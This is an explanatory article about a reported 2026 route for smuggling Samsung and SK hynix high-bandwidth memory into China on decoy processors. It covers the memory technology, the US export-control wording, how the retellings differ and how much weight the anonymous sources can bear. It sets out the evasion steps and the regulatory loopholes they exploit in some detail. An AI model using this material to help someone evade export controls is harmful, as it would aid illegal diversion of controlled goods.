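# The smuggling of South Korean high-bandwidth memory into China on decoy processors, reported in November 2026

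## Background: high-bandwidth memory and the controls on selling it to China

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically and placed beside a processor to feed it data very fast. The leading AI accelerators, the processors built for AI calculations, depend on it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. On 2 November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a way around that restriction, based on interviews with smugglers, customers of the Chinese technology company Huawei and others who know Huawei's supply chain. By their account, smugglers arrange for packaging companies to bond memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK hynix to deliberately weak processors. The smugglers export each package as an ordinary processor, and workshops in China then remove the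 memory for resale at about $4,000 a stack. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* and TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* covered the story the next day. TechRadar noted that analysts had reported a similar method in April 2025. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, a summary for the news site The Next Web, repeated The Information's caution that the full extent of the trade is unclear.

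### How a stack works

HBM uses DRAM, the kind of memory that serves as working memory in any computer. The maker stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) on a base die that carries logic circuits. Through-silicon vias, which are metal-filled holes in the dies, carry power and signals between layers. The finished stack measures 11 mm by 11 mm and is 0.72 mm high, according to Micron's *HBM3E product brief*.

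HBM is fast because it transfers many bits at once. A chip of ordinary graphics memory exchanges 32 bits at a time with its processor, while an HBM stack of the generations at issue here exchanges 1,024, each over its own wire. According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), a primer for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, more than a thousand wires run between stack and processor, too many to fit in so small a space on a circuit board or the usual base of a chip package. A packaging house, a company that bonds finished chips together, therefore mounts the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The stacks have to sit right against the processor, and they can occupy only two of its four edges because other connections need the remaining two. With so little room beside the processor,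 makers add capacity by making the stacks taller.

Unlike desktop computer memory, which plugs into a socket, a stack of high-bandwidth memory is useless until a packaging house joins it to a processor. The package that holds both is called a co-packaged chip.

AI developers pay for all this because their programs spend much of their time reading memory. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), an accelerator running a language model reads the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, from HBM, along with a growing record of the conversation so far. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 GB of HBM and a data rate of 3 terabytes per second, according to Patel and colleagues. At that rate, reading the full memory once takes about 27 milliseconds, so if the model and conversation record fill the memory, the H100 can make at most about 37 passes a second, however fast its arithmetic.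 Serving many users in the same pass raises total output but does not speed up any one reply.

AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an analysis of the export controls, concludes from this dependence that a company with an older generation of HBM makes an inferior product no matter how fast its processor is. This is clearest when running a finished model, as in the calculation above.

### The generations

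A stack's data rate is the number of connections multiplied by the rate of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E all have 1,024 data connections, so the data rate rose between generations because each connection got faster. Capacity grew with denser dies and taller stacks. The figures below are for SK hynix's products; other makers' parts differ slightly.

| Generation | Rate per connection | Data rate per stack | Capacity per stack | Start of mass production at SK hynix |
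|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 3.6 Gb/s | 460 GB/s | 16 GB | July 2020 |
| HBM3 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 16 or 24 GB | June 2022 |
| HBM3E | 9.6 Gb/s | about 1,200 GB/s | 24 or 36 GB | March 2024 |

In September 2024, SK hynix announced that it had begun mass production of an HBM3E stack with twelve 3 GB layers, six months after its eight-layer version (SK hynix, 2024). An accelerator carries several stacks, and their bandwidths add up. Tom's Hardware calculated in *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X* that eight twelve-layer stacks have a combined peak bandwidth of 9.83 terabytes per second, though it expected real products to run them below full speed. Together, the eight stacks hold 288 GB.

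HBM3E, the generation that the Shenzhen dealers are selling, is no longer the newest. SK hynix already supplies its successor, HBM4, and in June 2026 it shipped samples of the next generation, HBM4E, which hold 48 GB in twelve layers, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026).

### Who makes it and who wants it

SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers, and SK hynix is the largest of the three. Stacking is a large part of what makes HBM difficult for other companies to produce, because a failure at any layer can spoil the whole unit. In a simplified model used by Patel and colleagues, if each bond between layers succeeds 99 percent of the time, a stack with eight bonds succeeds about 92 percent of the time and one with twelve about 89 percent. They add that real losses are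 worse, because small misalignments that are harmless in a low stack can ruin a high one. They also think that the wafers themselves, with their thousands of vias, cause more losses than stacking does.

China's main entrant is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading DRAM maker. By August 2026 it was producing HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In late October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported that CXMT planned to go into production although only 20 to 30 percent of its output was usable. At SK hynix, about 70 percent is usable, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments*. As of 25 November, no Chinese maker had HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a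 record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

The best-known buyer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators, China's most prominent alternative to Nvidia's. The most powerful Ascend accelerators use HBM. Huawei now also ships HBM of its own, but Downing found no named source for it. One possible source is a supply chain that Patel and colleagues described in August 2025, in which XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, produced the wafers and SJSemi packaged them, both at research scale. Huawei still seems to need more memory than its own suppliers provide. According to Stan's summary of The Information's November report, it has asked some customers to find the memory for their accelerators themselves. Demand in the smuggling market therefore comes from companies that use Huawei's chips as well as from chip designers.

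Other Chinese designers need the same part. EconoTimes reported that in October 2026 CXMT sent engineering samples of its HBM3E to Cambricon, which designs AI processors, and to T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit. A designer that is still testing samples has to get its working supply from stockpiles or from abroad.

### How US export controls reach a Korean product

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern American trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS works largely through two lists.

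Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives a code, a technical description of the goods it covers and the destinations for which a seller needs a licence. The seller has to work out which entry fits its product, and the same shipment may need a licence under one entry but not under another. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and, in its paragraph c, HBM. BIS decides licence applications under policies it has announced beforehand. For HBM bound for China, the policy is a presumption of denial. The presumption does not apply if both the recipient and any parent company have their headquarters outside China and the other restricted countries. A Korean company can therefore expect a licence to supply its own plant in China, but not to supply a Chinese chip designer.

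A supplier needs a licence to send controlled goods to any organisation on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Huawei to the list in 2019, according to a short history of the controls by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security added another 140 organisations, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

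The foreign direct product rule can apply both lists to goods made outside the United States, such as a stack that Samsung makes in South Korea and sells to a buyer in Shenzhen. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers, but each sets two conditions. The item must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a country or an organisation that the particular version covers. An item that meets both conditions is subject to the US regulations, and its seller in Seoul needs a licence just as a seller in Texas would.

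Almost every modern chip meets the manufacturing condition. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip factories that one can presume any given chip was made with at least one of them. BIS also counts assembly, testing and packaging as production, so a chip from a factory with no American equipment would still meet the condition if the packaging line used any. BIS wrote this presumption into a neighbouring provision on chipmaking machinery, while HBM falls under the advanced computing version of the rule, but the finding about factories is relevant to both.

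The destination condition is looser. Sellers need a US licence to send HBM to China, Macau and a group of other restricted countries, or to a Chinese-owned company elsewhere if they know, or have reason to know, who the recipient is. A Korean maker can ordinarily send stacks to a packaging house in Taiwan for a non-Chinese chip designer without a US licence, and such sales are routine. The control therefore depends heavily on what the seller knows about its customer and on how the finished package is classified when it leaves for China.

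### The controls in order, 2022 to 2025

BIS created entry 3A090 and the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing on 7 October 2022. The new rules required licences for high-performance chips bound for China and for some of the machines that make them. In October 2023, BIS adjusted the performance limits and extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to more countries, partly to stop buyers from getting around the earlier rules.

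Both rounds dealt with processors, the computers that contain them and the equipment to make them. 3A090 still did not cover HBM sold by itself. So for more than two years, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best accelerators could still import Korean memory and put it beside a processor of its own design.

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added HBM to the entry. It said that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM, so controlling the memory would slow their production. The new paragraph covered every HBM stack then in production, including HBM2E. It did not cover most co-packaged chips, which BIS left to the existing limits on processors. The decoy processors in the 2026 reports depend on that exclusion. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM part.

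In a further rule on 16 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended and clarified parts of the December rule and set out additional checks on advanced chips for the factories that make them and the companies that package them.

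## What smugglers and brokers told reporters

Most public information about the decoy route comes from people who work in the trade. A smuggler described his business to The Information, and a broker who resells the memory in Shenzhen told the outlet the price of the memory. Neither is named in the coverage, nor are the outlet's other sources. Within two days, other publications had retold the story in English, Korean, Russian and Hungarian. They kept different parts of it, and several added their own material.

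### The route step by step

One smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data centre to use, according to Stan. TechRadar, drawing on the hardware site Wccftech, described him as a man in his forties who speaks Chinese and Korean and has a background in the Korean chip industry. His firm looks ordinary on paper, and its products give it a reason to order the best HBM in volume. A buyer with no chip of its own would have trouble explaining such an order to Samsung or SK hynix. The decoy processor also gives the smuggler a classification for exporting the memory.

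Packaging houses in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia then bond the memory and the processor to a single substrate, the base of a chip package. This stage looks like normal business from outside, because design firms without factories regularly hire packaging houses and Korean makers routinely send memory to them. It is not clear from the retellings whether the packaging houses know what the packages are for, or whether the decoy can use the memory beside it. A processor needs dedicated circuits to exchange data with HBM, and a chip that nobody intends to switch on could do without them.

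The smugglers send the finished packages to Hong Kong under the export code for processors to take advantage of the US exclusion for co-packaged chips. Couriers and daily commuters then carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Even with a decoy and a substrate attached, the stacks are small enough that many would fit in one suitcase.

In Shenzhen, workshops heat the packages until the solder softens. Technicians lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. Brokers sell the rest, mostly to customers of Huawei.

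Darth Sahara (2026), retelling The Information's report in Russian for the technology site iXBT.com in *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай*, wrote that brokers in China also sell stacks taken from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock from manufacturers whose projects were cancelled or cut back. A buyer in Shenzhen therefore cannot tell from a loose stack how it reached the market, and a broker with several suppliers may not know either. The market in Korean memory is good evidence that memory gets into China, but weaker evidence that it gets in on decoy processors.

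### What the smuggler and the broker said of themselves

The fullest personal details appear in *韓 HBM 없으면 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026), a Korean retelling for the business newspaper Herald Business. It includes an interview with a smuggler who has been ordering memory chips from South Korea and thinks it is time to wind up his business. He said that several other operators now use his route, and that regulators can notice it more easily as more people use it. He expects South Korea and the United States to tighten enforcement, and he plans to sell most of his stake in his company next year.

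This is probably the same man as the owner of the chip design firm. In both accounts the man owns a company and orders Korean memory, though 서 did not mention a design firm and TechRadar did not mention a planned sale. If so, much of what the public knows about the route from the order to the border may come from one interview.

The broker, who is in their twenties and deals in smuggled memory inside China, rejected the word "smuggler" and described the work as a contribution to the homeland, according to 서. 서 presented the remark as a sign that people in the smuggling market now see breaking the rules as patriotic, but the article gives no other example.

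Reporting on a related trade gives some support to a milder version of that claim. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus travelled through Asia and talked to middlemen, users and repairers who handle Nvidia processors that the United States bars from China. It concluded that in China the business is "just a market". A trader can hold that view without any thought of national service. The broker also profits from the shortage, and so has an obvious interest in the more flattering description.

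GamersNexus also found independent repair shops that salvage valuable chips from the dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia products. China therefore already had workers with heating equipment and experience handling delicate parts before the November report, which makes the workshop stage easier to believe. However, separating a memory stack from the processor beside it is a different job from lifting a chip off a circuit board.

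### How the retellings differ

Tom's Hardware described a route "from South Korea into China" in its headline, which gives the impression of a direct route. Seo's version does the same, because it leaves out Taiwan, Southeast Asia, Hong Kong and the couriers. The memory comes from South Korea, but the decoy packages may be made elsewhere. If a packaging house in Taiwan does the bonding, the memory leaves South Korea as ordinary HBM, and a Korean customs officer would see a routine sale. The memory then travels from Taiwan to Hong Kong as part of a "processor" and enters the mainland in somebody's bag. The officer could find a decoy package only if the bonding had taken place in South Korea.

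Tom's Hardware called the packages "legal exports" in the same headline, and asked in a line below it whether the trade is smuggling if it is technically legal. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), a short Hungarian retelling, dropped the question and stated that the memory reaches the Chinese market legally through Hong Kong. According to TechRadar, the story reached a much wider audience through a summary on X by the Chinese technology commentator AB Kuai.Dong, who had already called the arrangement a "compliant export".

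Whether the export complies with the US rule depends on the rule's wording. Even if the shipment to Hong Kong complies, that would not explain why commuters carry the packages on to Shenzhen in their bags. A company that trusted its paperwork could send them by freight. Using commuters suggests that the traders do not want mainland customs to examine the goods, although they may be trying to avoid import taxes or delays rather than questions about export controls.

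Accounts of the decoy processor vary too. IBTimes UK's *Smugglers Reportedly Pair $4,000 AI Memory With Cheap Server Chips* (2026) and the Korean retellings described low-end server processors, which might suggest old stock bought in bulk. Stan, TechRadar and Tom's Hardware wrote that the smuggler's own firm supplies the processor. The difference matters for detecting the trade, because a firm that designs its own chip has to pay a factory to make it and give a packaging house the drawings, so it leaves more records than a dealer in second-hand parts.

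The accounts also differ in smaller ways because of translation and summary. Stan wrote that Huawei told some customers its coming Ascend 960DT accelerator would run "largely" on Samsung and SK hynix memory. 서 used a Korean expression closer to "a considerable part", which doesn't necessarily mean most of it. HardverFokusz.hu attributed the whole scheme to Chinese companies, though the only operator the other retellings describe came from the Korean chip industry.

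The table sorts some of the details by origin. It includes Wccftech and The Decoder, another technology news site, because two of the retellings relied on them.

| Detail | Where it appears | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler's age, languages and career | TechRadar | The Information, by way of Wccftech |
| Packaging in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia | Stan, TechRadar | The Information |
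| Luggage, car boots and commuters | Stan, TechRadar | The Information |
| Broker's patriotism, smuggler's plan to sell | 서 | The Information |
| Memory from old Nvidia accelerators and surplus stock | Darth Sahara | The Information, by way of The Decoder |
| Exact wording of the US exclusion | TechRadar | The US rule of December 2024 |
| A similar method in April 2025 | TechRadar | The research firm SemiAnalysis |
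| Dismantling of Nvidia gaming cards for AI use | HardverFokusz.hu | No source given |

Together, these versions contain more than The Information's sources said. The legal analysis and the 2025 precedent are useful, but neither came from the smuggler or the broker. The gaming cards belong to a separate trade and have no bearing on whether the decoy route exists.

### How much weight the testimony can bear

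The retellings do not strengthen the evidence, because they all depend on the same interviews. Stan said The Next Web had not independently verified the report. A second Korean version, *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026), has the same quotation from the same broker in their twenties and gives the facts in nearly the same order as 서's version. The $4,000 price, which appears in almost every article, also comes from this broker.

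The people interviewed would also know different things. The smuggler would know what he ordered, who packaged it, how he declared it and who carried it. The broker would know what buyers in Shenzhen pay. Huawei's customers could report what Huawei had told them about memory for its accelerators, but a customer who buys loose stacks has no need to learn how they crossed a border. The source for the workshop stage is the least clear. Stan listed smugglers, Huawei customers and "others familiar with its supply chain" among the people interviewed. That last group could include someone who has removed memory from a package, but no retelling quotes such a person.

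The sources' incentives to talk are harder to judge. The smuggler admitted to conduct that he expects two governments to pursue, and publicity makes his own route riskier. People seldom invent stories that could put them out of business, which makes his account more credible. However, his anonymity and his plan to leave make the admission less risky, and he could benefit a little if his talk of crowding and tighter enforcement kept newcomers away. The broker's interest is clearer, since a high price in the press gives every seller a figure to quote to the next buyer. These incentives do not show that either of them lied, but they are a reason to trust the smuggler more on how the route works than on how many people use it, and to check the broker's price against other evidence.

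TechRadar noted that the report included no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. With a company name, an outsider could look up the firm in corporate registers and trade records, and ask its packaging house what the firm had hired it to make. If customs had seized a package, an official with no stake in the trade would have examined the contents. Without a failure rate, nobody can work out how many stacks a smuggler has to buy to sell a hundred.

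The retellings contain no picture of a decoy package either. Stan's article has a stock photograph of someone fitting a processor into a computer, IBTimes UK used an image from the website of Micron, which is not involved in the story, and Darth Sahara used an AI-generated illustration.

An earlier investigation by the same outlet had firmer physical evidence. In May 2024, its reporters visited the Hong Kong warehouse of a broker who gave only his first name, Mike. *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024) reported that the warehouse held 600 Dell and Supermicro servers, each with eight of Nvidia's restricted H100 accelerators, for a total of 4,800. Mike was nearly as anonymous as the people in the 2026 story, and he too gave his own explanation for his success, crediting "strong personal relationships" with sales staff. But the visit tied his story to a stated quantity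 of goods from named manufacturers in a known city. No retelling of the memory story mentions a comparable visit to a workshop or a store of decoy packages.

It is still reasonable to believe that the smuggler and the broker exist and do roughly what they say. Epoch AI listed the outlet's 2024 reporting, alongside that of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, as having found widespread evidence of banned chips entering China. Late in 2023, analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, thought the volume of smuggled chips was still fairly low but expected it to grow. In Epoch AI's view, the newspapers' findings confirmed that forecast. A news organisation that has found real smugglers before is more likely to have found them again, and its editors presumably know the sources' names, which readers do not.

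Their accounts reveal much less about scale. The Information wrote that the technique "has begun to catch on among smugglers", but acknowledged that the full extent of the trade is unclear. Some retellings were less careful. TechRadar wrote that packages were being smuggled "en masse" in an article that also noted the lack of shipment volumes. The closest thing to a measurement is the smuggler's remark that several other operators now share his route. He did not say how many packages any of them move, so they could be shipping a few hundred stacks a year or many thousands.

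## What the text of the export rule says

According to Stan, the US rules classify a chip package by its processor, not by the memory attached to it. This description and the claim that the decoy packages are legal exports both come from one technical note in entry 3A090. The note exempts many packages that contain HBM from the memory control, but only if they meet a condition that a decoy may not meet. Even if a decoy meets it, other parts of the regulations can still forbid the shipment.

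### The wording in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote paragraph c of the entry, which covers HBM, in December 2024 and has since amended the text around it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added a long note on advanced processors to paragraph a, which covers the most powerful chips. A month later, BIS reprinted the whole entry in a correction with the same title (2025) because of a mistake in the table of destinations. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed a deadline in the January note until the end of 2026. None of these three documents changed the substance of paragraph c, and TechRadar quoted its condition for packages as current law in November 2026.

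The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also changed how officials review license applications for certain chips bound for China, which they now consider case by case. The rule amended other parts of the regulations but did not change the control list.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for the most powerful chips, and in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme's new requirements. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters then could not tell whether an older requirement still obliged them to get a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies take delivery. BIS issued guidance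 in June 2026 confirming that the older requirement still applies. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), listed paragraphs a and b among the entries that the guidance covers. The matching requirement for memory is in a separate provision, which the AI Diffusion Rule does not seem to have moved.

### How the rule measures memory

Paragraph c controls HBM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. To find the density of a loose stack, an exporter divides its data rate by the area it covers. SK hynix's HBM3E transfers about 1,200 GB/s, and Micron gives the size of its own HBM3E stack as 11 mm by 11 mm, or 121 square millimetres. At that size, SK hynix's stack has a density of about 9.9, roughly five times the limit. Small differences in stack size between makers do not affect the result, because an HBM3E stack would have to cover 600 square millimetres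 to bring its density down to the limit. At the same 121 square millimetres, SK hynix's HBM3 has a density of 6.8 and its HBM2E 3.8.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it used density rather than the data rate alone because chip designers could have got around a data-rate limit by switching to a larger number of smaller stacks at little extra cost. The paragraph also covers any DRAM that exceeds the limit, even if it does not follow the industry's published HBM standards, so a maker cannot avoid the rule by departing slightly from the standard design.

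For a stack inside a package, the exporter uses the memory bandwidth of the packaged device and the area of the whole package. This provision gives the owner of a decoy an argument, discussed below.

### The exception for slower memory

Some packaging houses in China belong to American or allied companies, and chip designers send memory there for ordinary work. BIS created an exception for this trade so that each shipment would not need its own licence. The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*:

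- The memory must have a density below 3.3.
- The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, and no Chinese parent.
- The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors cannot use the exception.
- The processor in the finished chip must stay below the limits in 3A090.

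A packaging site with an American or allied owner must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the chips to the designer. Any other site must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. If the count is off by more than 1 percent, the exporter must stop supplying that designer and that site until it has an explanation. If it finds none, it must report to BIS within 60 days.

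HBM3E's bandwidth density is three times the exception's limit, and even SK hynix's HBM2E is slightly over. HBM2, the generation before HBM2E, fits within the limit. It transfers about 256 GB/s per stack and has a density between 2 and 3 GB/s per square millimeter.

BIS had evidently considered that memory could go missing during packaging. But the provision requires only those using the exception to count stacks, and routine sales from South Korea to Taiwan do not need the exception. Counting would not expose a decoy anyway, because every stack is still in its documented place when the packaging house finishes its work.

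### How the rule treats a package with a processor

The technical note to paragraph c excludes packages that contain both HBM and a logic chip, "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing". BIS explained that its concern was HBM exported as a stand-alone product, and it considered the controls on other products sufficient for HBM built into them. An exporter with such a package therefore tests the processor against paragraphs a and b instead of applying paragraph c.

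The main measure there is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Datasheets count this as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In practice, an exporter multiplies the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is the main threshold.

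A decoy that performs 10 trillion 8-bit operations a second would have a TPP of 10 × 8 = 80, one-sixtieth of that threshold. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Paragraphs a and b also set lower TPP thresholds for chips with high performance density. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies that use non-planar transistors.

| Test | TPP | Performance density |
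|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

None of the rule's tests applies to a processor with a TPP below 1,600, so the invented decoy passes them all, whatever its size. A TPP of 1,600 corresponds to 200 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the decoy could be almost twenty times as fast and still pass. A modest processor that works would therefore get through as easily as a useless one, and would look better to an inspector.

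None of these tests depends on the attached memory, so the decoy has a TPP of 80 whether it carries no HBM or eight stacks.

A chip that falls outside 3A090 may still belong in a less restrictive entry. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the original controls, lists entry 3A991.p, which covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. The invented decoy would fit this entry, but a chip that performs 7 trillion would not meet that threshold. Goods in 3A991 generally need no licence for China unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

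### Whether processing is the decoy's dominant function

All of this applies only if processing is the package's dominant function. BIS did not define "dominant function" in the entry or give a way to measure it.

On an ordinary reading of the rule, processing is not the dominant function of a decoy package. According to the account given to The Information, nobody intends to switch the processor on, and the workshop in Shenzhen throws it away. TechRadar made a similar argument, writing that processing can hardly be the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. Value is an imperfect guide to function, because HBM also accounts for much of the cost of a genuine AI accelerator, though the imbalance in a decoy package is extreme.

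BIS also anticipated that somebody might attach a token piece of logic to a stack. Under the note, BIS still controls HBM that is "permanently affixed" to a chip designed as a control interface, meaning one that manages the memory and carries its signals but does little else. The more a smuggler strips down the decoy to save money, the closer it comes to that description. The smuggler could argue that the stack is not permanently affixed because a workshop can remove it, but this would hurt the smuggler's case more than help it. BIS exempted packages because the memory in them had become part of another product, and a stack that somebody attached in order to remove it later has barely become part of one.

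The licence exception also supports the stricter reading. BIS allowed packaging sites in China to attach loose HBM to weak processors only if the memory was slow and somebody kept records of where it went. It would be strange for BIS to control HBM2 this carefully but allow HBM3E into China on any weak processor.

In explaining the rule, BIS referred exporters to section 770.2 of the regulations. Under that section, parts built into a machine take the machine's classification if they are normal components of it or were not built in as a device to evade a licence requirement. A decoy package is almost a textbook case of such a device. However, the section joins its two conditions with "or", so a defendant could argue that HBM is a normal component of processors and that the motive is therefore irrelevant. A prosecutor would reply that HBM is not a normal component of low-end server chips.

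A smuggler's lawyer could still defend the shipments on several grounds. The memory in any package supplies data to the processor, so if the processor works at all, the lawyer could argue that the package's purpose is processing. The condition concerns function, and a slow processor has the same function as a fast one. BIS also accepted that harmless products contain HBM. A temporary general licence in the same rule, due to expire on 31 December 2026, lets certain companies supply stacks for products sold in any country if the finished product is not restricted. BIS gave consumer electronics as the reason for the licence. According to TechRadar, analysts at SemiAnalysis read the December rule narrowly when they described a similar route in April 2025: "The HBM export ban is specifically for raw HBM packages."

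The sentence about the area of the package offers another defence, though one that probably rests on a misreading. One HBM3E stack in a package of more than 600 square millimetres, a square about 25 mm on each side, has a density below 2, and many processor packages are larger than that. If the sentence applies to packages that contain a processor, the decoy falls outside paragraph c whatever its dominant function. But that reading would also take many full-sized AI accelerators out of paragraph c, and BIS would hardly have needed a separate exclusion for them. The sentence makes better sense as a rule for memory packaged without a processor. However, BIS did not limit it that way, and a court would have to deal with the words as they are.

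The vagueness also makes the rule harder to enforce. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that controls on processors would work better with "verifiable technical metrics", such as the manufacturing process and the number of transistors. It reasoned that foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) could not reliably judge performance from a customer's design. Dominant function is much harder to verify than performance. A customs officer with a sealed package and a plausible datasheet cannot tell whether anyone will use the processor. Criminal penalties under US export law also require a wilful violation, and a defendant can point to the unclear wording to argue that the mistake was honest, but BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent.

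The exporter's case depends largely on whether the decoy processor works, which is still unknown. If it cannot exchange data with the memory beside it, the exporter cannot credibly claim that the package is for processing. If it runs software and reads the memory, even slowly, the exporter has a reasonable argument on paragraph c alone. An exporter who is unsure could ask BIS for a written classification before shipping, but a smuggler who did so would have to describe the product honestly.

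### Whether US law reaches the package at all

Classification also matters because a package assembled in Taiwan from Korean memory is a foreign product, and US law applies to it only through something like the foreign direct product rule. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that foreign-made HBM came under the advanced computing version of that rule because BIS added it to 3A090. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes a January 2025 extension of the rule to 3A090 chips made anywhere in the world with a sufficient American connection. This version of the rule generally does not apply to packages outside 3A090, so if the smugglers are right about the classification, their package may not be subject to US export law at all unless another provision covers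 it.

The government would have an easier case over the loose memory, because each stack is plainly HBM under paragraph c before it is packaged. US regulations treat goods that pass through one country on the way to another as an export to the final destination. If the smuggler planned from the start to send the stacks to Shenzhen, the government could argue that the packaging house was a stop on the way, and that the stacks needed a licence when they left South Korea. The smuggler could reply that the stacks became part of a different product in Taiwan, but that again depends on whether the product was real.

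Section 764.2 of the regulations also prohibits any transaction made with intent to evade them. If the smuggler repeated in court his explanation of why his firm makes its processors, he would come close to admitting that intent. This is the main weakness in calling the trade a "compliant export", because the prohibition is aimed at conduct that looks compliant on paper.

### The buyer and the use

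Huawei's entry on the Entity List carries a footnote that activates another version of the foreign direct product rule. This version covers a wide range of goods made with US technology or equipment when the supplier knows that they will go into components or equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders. A supplier who knows that the memory will go into Huawei's Ascend accelerators therefore needs a licence, even if the package is an ordinary processor under every test in 3A090.

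Section 744.23 restricts exports based on how they will be used. It requires a licence for chips in several lower entries, including 3A991, if the exporter knows that they are for a supercomputer in China. The invented decoy, with its 10 trillion operations a second, would need a licence under this section if US law applied to it and the exporter knew it was for such a supercomputer.

Under these rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a person's deliberate failure to ask. The smuggler plainly has it. A packaging house that is asked to bond the most expensive memory on the market to a nearly worthless processor might have it too, depending on what it saw and asked. A Korean memory maker that sold to an apparently normal design firm is less likely to have it, at least until something about the orders gives it reason for doubt.

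### Hong Kong

Sending the packages to Hong Kong first does not avoid the licence requirement under US export law. BIS stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination in December 2020, and its January 2025 rule treats the territory as part of China. A package that needs a licence for Shenzhen also needs one for Hong Kong, and whoever ships it to Hong Kong without a licence breaks the law at that point. When a commuter later carries it to the mainland in a bag, that counts as movement within China.

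### The presumption about advanced chips

Under the January 2025 note to paragraph a, a foundry or packaging house that wants to export an advanced logic chip must presume that the chip falls under that paragraph. A logic chip counts as advanced if a foundry made it on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors. BIS wrote the note with shell companies in mind. It had seen Chinese buyers use intermediaries to obtain advanced chips, and it worried that a customer could understate a chip's performance to the foundry.

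The company can rebut the presumption with a datasheet from a designer that BIS has approved, or from a designer that is based in Taiwan or an allied country and has agreed to supply information about itself. It can also show that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but only if the foundry or a packaging house on BIS's approved list did the packaging. The first version of that list had 24 companies, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea.

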